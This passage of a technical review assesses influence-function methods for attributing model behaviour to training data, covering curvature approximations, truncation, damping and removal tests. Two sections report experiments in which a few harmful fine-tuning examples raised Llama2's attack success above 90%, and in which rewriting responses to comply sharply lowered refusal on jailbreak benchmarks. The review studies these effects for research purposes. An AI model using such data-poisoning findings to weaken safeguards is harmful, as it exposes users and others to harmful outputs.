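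Neither MIT nor Diario TI mentions a test of influence functions, truncated or not, in this study, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether truncation reduces false attributions. Damping or a hard cut would shrink some scores, but one example would still rank first.

### Which corrected scores have leave-one-out evidence

The table lists tests in which researchers removed one example at a time and compared a truncated or otherwise corrected score with the measured effect.

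| Score | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated series | Logistic regression, retrained (Koh and Liang) | Close match in size |
| Truncated series | Further training, six datasets (Wei and colleagues) | Steady match, below the dot product's peak |
| Damped inverse | Network with 2,616 parameters, restarted from trained parameters (Koh and Liang) | Correlation of 0.86 |
| Smoothed hinge loss | Linear classifier, retrained (Koh and Liang) | Over-scoring largely removed |
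| Unrolled differentiation | Concrete data, hundreds of seeds (*Distributional Training Data Attribution*) | Correlation approaching 0.9 |
| EK-FAC | Further training, six datasets (Wei and colleagues) | As good as the truncated series or better on three, worse on three |
| Random projection (TRAK) | Simulation with exact retraining (Tong and colleagues) | Scores too small |
| Random projection (TRAK, one model) | Further training (Wei and colleagues) | Poor match |

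For leverage-corrected scores, the strong evidence comes from linear and logistic regression, not from ordinary deep networks.

None of these papers tests the discarding of small eigenvalues, the most literal form of truncation, by removing one example and retraining. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* used Arnoldi iteration to find bad training data. Wei and colleagues describe that method but did not include it in their experiments. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* combined EK-FAC with a cutoff that discarded eigenvalues below one ten-thousandth of the largest in each layer, but compared it with retraining only after removing 10% of the data. Lyu and colleagues tested updates restricted to a subset of parameters by deleting whole classes. Wang and colleagues relied on the LDS to evaluate ASTRA.

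A leave-one-out test of the hard cut would be practical on a small network. Removing 50 examples from the concrete data one at a time, with 300 seeds for each, would take 15,000 training runs, plus 300 on the full dataset, but each run lasts only 580 steps. Fitting a line to the averaged effects would show whether the cut brings the scores closer to the right size or only makes them smaller.

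## Tests that remove groups of examples, and tests on language models

Removing half the training data has an effect large enough to detect despite the noise between training runs, but a group test checks only sums of scores, in which individual errors can cancel. Group tests can check size as well as rank, as the tests on logistic regression did, but researchers have mostly tested only rank in neural networks. None of the experiments below compares the size of a score with the size of a measured change.

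### What each approximation of the Hessian costs

Every approximation of the Hessian discards or distorts some curvature. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much this harms the scores, using networks so small that they could also compute the exact Hessian. They compared five matrices, each a further simplification of the one before:

1. the exact Hessian
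2. the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters
3. a block-diagonal version, which ignores curvature linking parameters in different layers
4. EK-FAC, which also simplifies the eigenvectors within each layer
5. K-FAC, which simplifies the eigenvalues too

In a linear layer, the gradient on the weights for one input is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC averages the two separately and multiplies the results, as if they were statistically independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block of curvature has a trillion entries, but K-FAC stores only two matrices with a million entries each. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues from gradients.

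The networks classified tiny images of handwritten digits, with 1,617 images in the training set. For each of eight combinations of depth, width and training time, Hong and colleagues trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data, and computed the LDS. To measure the error of each matrix, they applied its inverse to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the product was from the original gradient.

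More faithful matrices generally gave higher LDS. The table breaks down the total increase in error and the total loss of LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC for an eight-layer network.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
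| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Their figures support this for the error but not for the LDS. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC added the most error in six of the eight settings, but it lowered the LDS the most in only two, and it always accounted for less than half of the total drop. The size of an approximation's curvature error is evidently a poor guide to how much it harms the ranking.

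The Gauss-Newton step may do so much harm after 10 epochs because the curvature it discards is weighted by the network's remaining errors on the training data, and so shrinks as the network fits the data better. But the result is odd, because an exact Hessian early in training probably has negative eigenvalues, which give their terms in the score the wrong sign. The uncertainty was also larger early in training, so this is weak evidence for abandoning the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

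None of this shows whether to discard flat directions. In every version, the researchers dropped eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, used no damping, and never varied the threshold. With that threshold, the formula can multiply a gradient component by up to 10,000. With their learning rate of 0.03, which declined during training, 10 epochs could multiply it by only about 8. Scores from the 10-epoch networks could therefore contain terms over a thousand times too large, and this would affect the LDS only if it changed the order of the sums.

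### Keeping the steepest directions in GPT-2

A test of a compression method comes closer to testing truncation. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, wanted to store the gradient of every training example so that they could reuse it for later queries. A single gradient for GPT-2 takes 162 MB, so they compressed it as follows:

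1. Write the gradient in terms of EK-FAC's eigenvectors, and divide each component by √(h + λ), where h is the curvature and λ the damping. The dot product with a query gradient rescaled the same way is the usual damped score.
2. Keep only the directions with the largest h.
3. Within those, find the directions along which the rescaled training gradients are largest on average.
4. Store only the sign of each remaining component, plus one average magnitude per layer.

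The second step applies a hard cut on top of damping. The cut should do little harm on average, because the mean squared size of a rescaled component is roughly h/(h + λ), which is close to zero in flat directions, where h is much smaller than λ. But if one example has a large gradient in a direction where the others have almost none, the cut removes most of that example's score. Such examples tend to have high leverage.

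On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than other compression methods did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB it nearly matched uncompressed K-FAC. At one bit per component, 384 KB holds about 3 million components, while GPT-2's full gradient here has 81 million. Heo and colleagues also removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its perplexity rose. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. It rose more after removing the examples their method ranked highest than after removing those chosen by the other compression methods.

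Uncompressed EK-FAC performed best among the methods that can handle very large models, so truncation saved storage here but did not improve the ranking. Wang and colleagues found that truncation lowered the LDS, but they had first weakened the damping, and truncation has less to remove when damping is at its ordinary strength.

Storing only signs also changes the size of the scores. If the components were normally distributed with equal spread, every score would shrink to about 64% of its value, which would not affect the results of the LDS or the removal test.

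### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids the inverse Hessian. It starts from the trained parameters and takes many small training steps, each with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. After each step, it records the loss on the training examples and the queries. A training example's score for a query is the covariance between their losses across the steps. If the random moves that make the model worse on an article also tend to make it worse at answering a question, the article gets a high score for that question.

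The covariance comes from the distribution that the sampler aims for:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²)

Here θ₀ is the trained model and γ is the strength of the pull. Giving example z a small extra weight ε multiplies this density by exp(−εL(z, θ)). The average loss on the query q then changes at the rate

−Cov(L(q, θ), L(z, θ))

so taking away weight changes it by the covariance with a plus sign. This is exact for small changes in weight, even if the Hessian has no inverse.

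The pull towards θ₀ is what keeps flat directions under control. Along a direction with curvature h in the average loss, the samples have a variance of about 1/(nh + γ). Without the pull, this would grow without limit as h approaches zero, but with it the variance never exceeds 1/γ as long as the curvature is not negative. To leading order the score is

(1/n) qᵀ (H + (γ/n) I)⁻¹ g

where q and g are the query and training gradients. This is the familiar influence score with damping of γ/n.

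The higher-order terms respond to changes in curvature further out. An example is the earlier loss of 0.0005x² + 0.25x⁴, in a model with 1,000 training examples and no pull. The curvature at x = 0 implies a variance of 1, but the loss rises steeply further out, which limits the samples to a variance of 0.021. The ordinary formula predicts that removing one example will move the parameter by 1, but the minimum moves by 0.097. The Bayesian version predicts 0.021, which is too small for the minimum but nearly right for the shift in the distribution's average, the quantity the method estimates.

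In practice, Kreer and colleagues replace n in the sampler with a smaller number that they tune. They used 200 with γ = 10,000 for an image network, which corresponds to damping of 50 by the formula above. Damping that strong makes the leading term almost a plain dot product of gradients, except in very steep directions. Both constants affect the size of every score, so there is no particular reason to expect the sizes to match the changes produced by retraining.

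They tested the method on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained the network on 100 random subsets and repeated the whole experiment five times. The Bayesian scores had about the same LDS as EK-FAC's, slightly higher with small datasets and slightly lower with large ones. Both had a higher LDS than the dot product and single-model TRAK. The results varied considerably between repetitions.

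This comparison has three limitations. EK-FAC's damping was 0.00000001, so the experiment compared very strong damping with almost none. The scores came from a network trained for eight epochs, but the retrained networks were trained for one, and an example's effect depends on the length of training. The paper also computes the LDS in an unusual way. It correlates predictions with outcomes across test images for each training subset, whereas the usual formula correlates them across subsets for each test image. A method can therefore score well partly by predicting which images are hard for any model.

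The Bayesian scores did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on 100 random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. After a wide search for good settings, the Bayesian scores had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the dot product. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. The method's main advantage for large models is its speed when there are few queries. In tests on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at the largest sizes.

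### Do the top-ranked examples matter?

Many studies of large language models choose a behaviour with a known source in the training data and check whether that source ranks first, instead of retraining the model thousands of times.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did badly by this standard. In one test they fine-tuned the chat models Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones, using LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. They then took harmful answers from the tuned models and checked how often the top-ranked training example was harmful. The table gives the results for Llama2-7b. RepSim compares the model's internal representations of two texts and uses no gradients.

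| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Because 8% of the data is harmful, picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time. LiSSA's 0.3% is too far below that to be noise. Presumably a few benign examples had such large scores that they ranked first for nearly every query, which is the problem that relative influence is meant to correct. LiSSA did better on Mistral, at 21%.

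Fine-tuning on the mixture with 8% harmful data raised the share of successful attacks on Llama2 from 0.24% to over 90%, while fine-tuning on benign data alone gave 0.48%, so the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. But the leave-one-out effect of any one of the 20 harmful examples could still be small.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure: errors in the inverse-Hessian-vector product, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not change behaviour. Their results suggest that the curvature correction had very little effect. On Mistral, LiSSA's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the plain dot product's in every test, so the failure there comes largely from the dot product. Their objection to the definition is partly right, because a score predicts a change in the query's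 loss, and the loss can change without changing the text the model writes.

Sindlinger and colleagues first retrained models to confirm that the data they were looking for mattered. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained matching models without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. With the largest model, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, which is about chance. They computed scores only for queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

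They compared three treatments of curvature: none (GradSim), a matrix built from compressed gradients (TrackStar), and K-FAC. To isolate the pattern, they took each sentence's score for the correct query and subtracted its score for a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself". K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. For the largest model, the share of top-ten sentences that contained the pattern reached 86% for phrases like "there are few", but only 30% for reflexives like "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

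Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model choose "himself". The results for facts are harder to interpret because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned just one of the two things a fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both.

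The researchers corrected for over-scoring by dividing each score by the lengths of the gradients. This stopped examples with huge gradients from ranking too high, but it let short texts do so instead. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which one name makes up much of the text. The correction also removed any information about how large the scores had been, so this experiment could test only the ranking.

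EK-FAC's better eigenvalues did not clearly help here, although they had helped in Hong and colleagues' digit experiments. Hong and colleagues tested sums of scores over half a dataset, while Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten top-ranked sentences. Changes in eigenvalues can easily reorder the sums without changing the top ten. Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed the gradients before using them.

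### Scores diluted across a document

A document's score is an average over all its tokens, and a fact may occupy only a few of them. Yu and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. They trained three models for each version of the dataset and measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that ranked in the top N by score.

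As the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Part of this drop may reflect correct scoring, because redundant documents have small leave-one-out effects. But irrelevant documents that resembled the query also lowered recall, which redundancy does not explain.

The researchers trace much of the problem to the loss function. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is

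∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

The factor 1 − p is the model's remaining error on that token. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1, and the tokens it learned the fact from contribute almost nothing. This is the same under-scoring of memorised examples, but within a single document. Yu and colleagues remove the factor by taking the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). They also average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

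In one test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, the dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, also did well throughout, because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

They then ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of facts and the texts that state them. They deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured the fall in factual accuracy. With the largest number of deletions, changing the loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Changing both the loss and the choice of tokens increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. The choice of tokens made little difference in this test, so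 most of the improvement came from changing the loss.

This is good evidence that ordinary scores rank important documents too low, but the corrected scores still don't estimate how large an effect removing a document would have. Changing the loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.99, whether or not the effect of removing the document is larger by that factor.

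### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports less encouraging results from a removal test. The researchers fine-tuned four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% predicted to strengthen abstention most ("helpful") or weaken it most ("harmful"), then retrained the models with those examples either deleted or given double weight. Every run used the same training order.

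Neither change worked reliably. The effects were often no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent relationship between the weight and the behaviour.

The researchers then kept the selected instructions but replaced the responses with ones that either declined to answer or answered. This changed abstention in the intended direction in all four models, much more than rewriting random examples did. They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests in the seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives its scores on two sets of harmful prompts, where a higher score is safer. Without any changes, it scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

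| Change | WildJailbreak, helpful | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, helpful | HarmBench, harmful | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

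Deleting the supposedly helpful examples did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples lowered safety slightly. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but choosing them by influence had an uneven advantage over choosing them at random. On WildJailbreak, for example, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the helpful ones. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse halved the model's score on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

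Rewriting an example removes one gradient and adds another, so the original score does not estimate the effect of rewriting. When the researchers rewrote the examples to abstain and recalculated their influence, the scores rose sharply, and those of the harmful examples changed sign. The ranking seems useful for finding instructions where a new response can teach the model something relevant, but this doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of deleting examples.

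Deletion worked better for Yu and colleagues and for Heo and colleagues, probably because of what they measured. A model may learn a fact from only a few documents, so deleting them can leave it with no other source. Many examples teach a model to decline a question, and it may have learned much of this before fine-tuning, so the remaining 97.5% of the data can make up for the deleted examples. Perplexity also reflects small changes in every prediction, whereas the result of an abstention test changes only when the model switches from answering to declining.

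The weak effects of deletion therefore don't establish that the scores were too large. The scores may have correctly predicted a tiny change, and the ranking may only have sorted examples that hardly mattered. EK-FAC ranked the examples by their predicted effect on the average log-probability of 300 target responses, and the researchers could measure that quantity in the models they had already retrained. They could then check whether the scores were too large by comparing the measured change with the summed scores of the deleted examples, including the factor 1/n.
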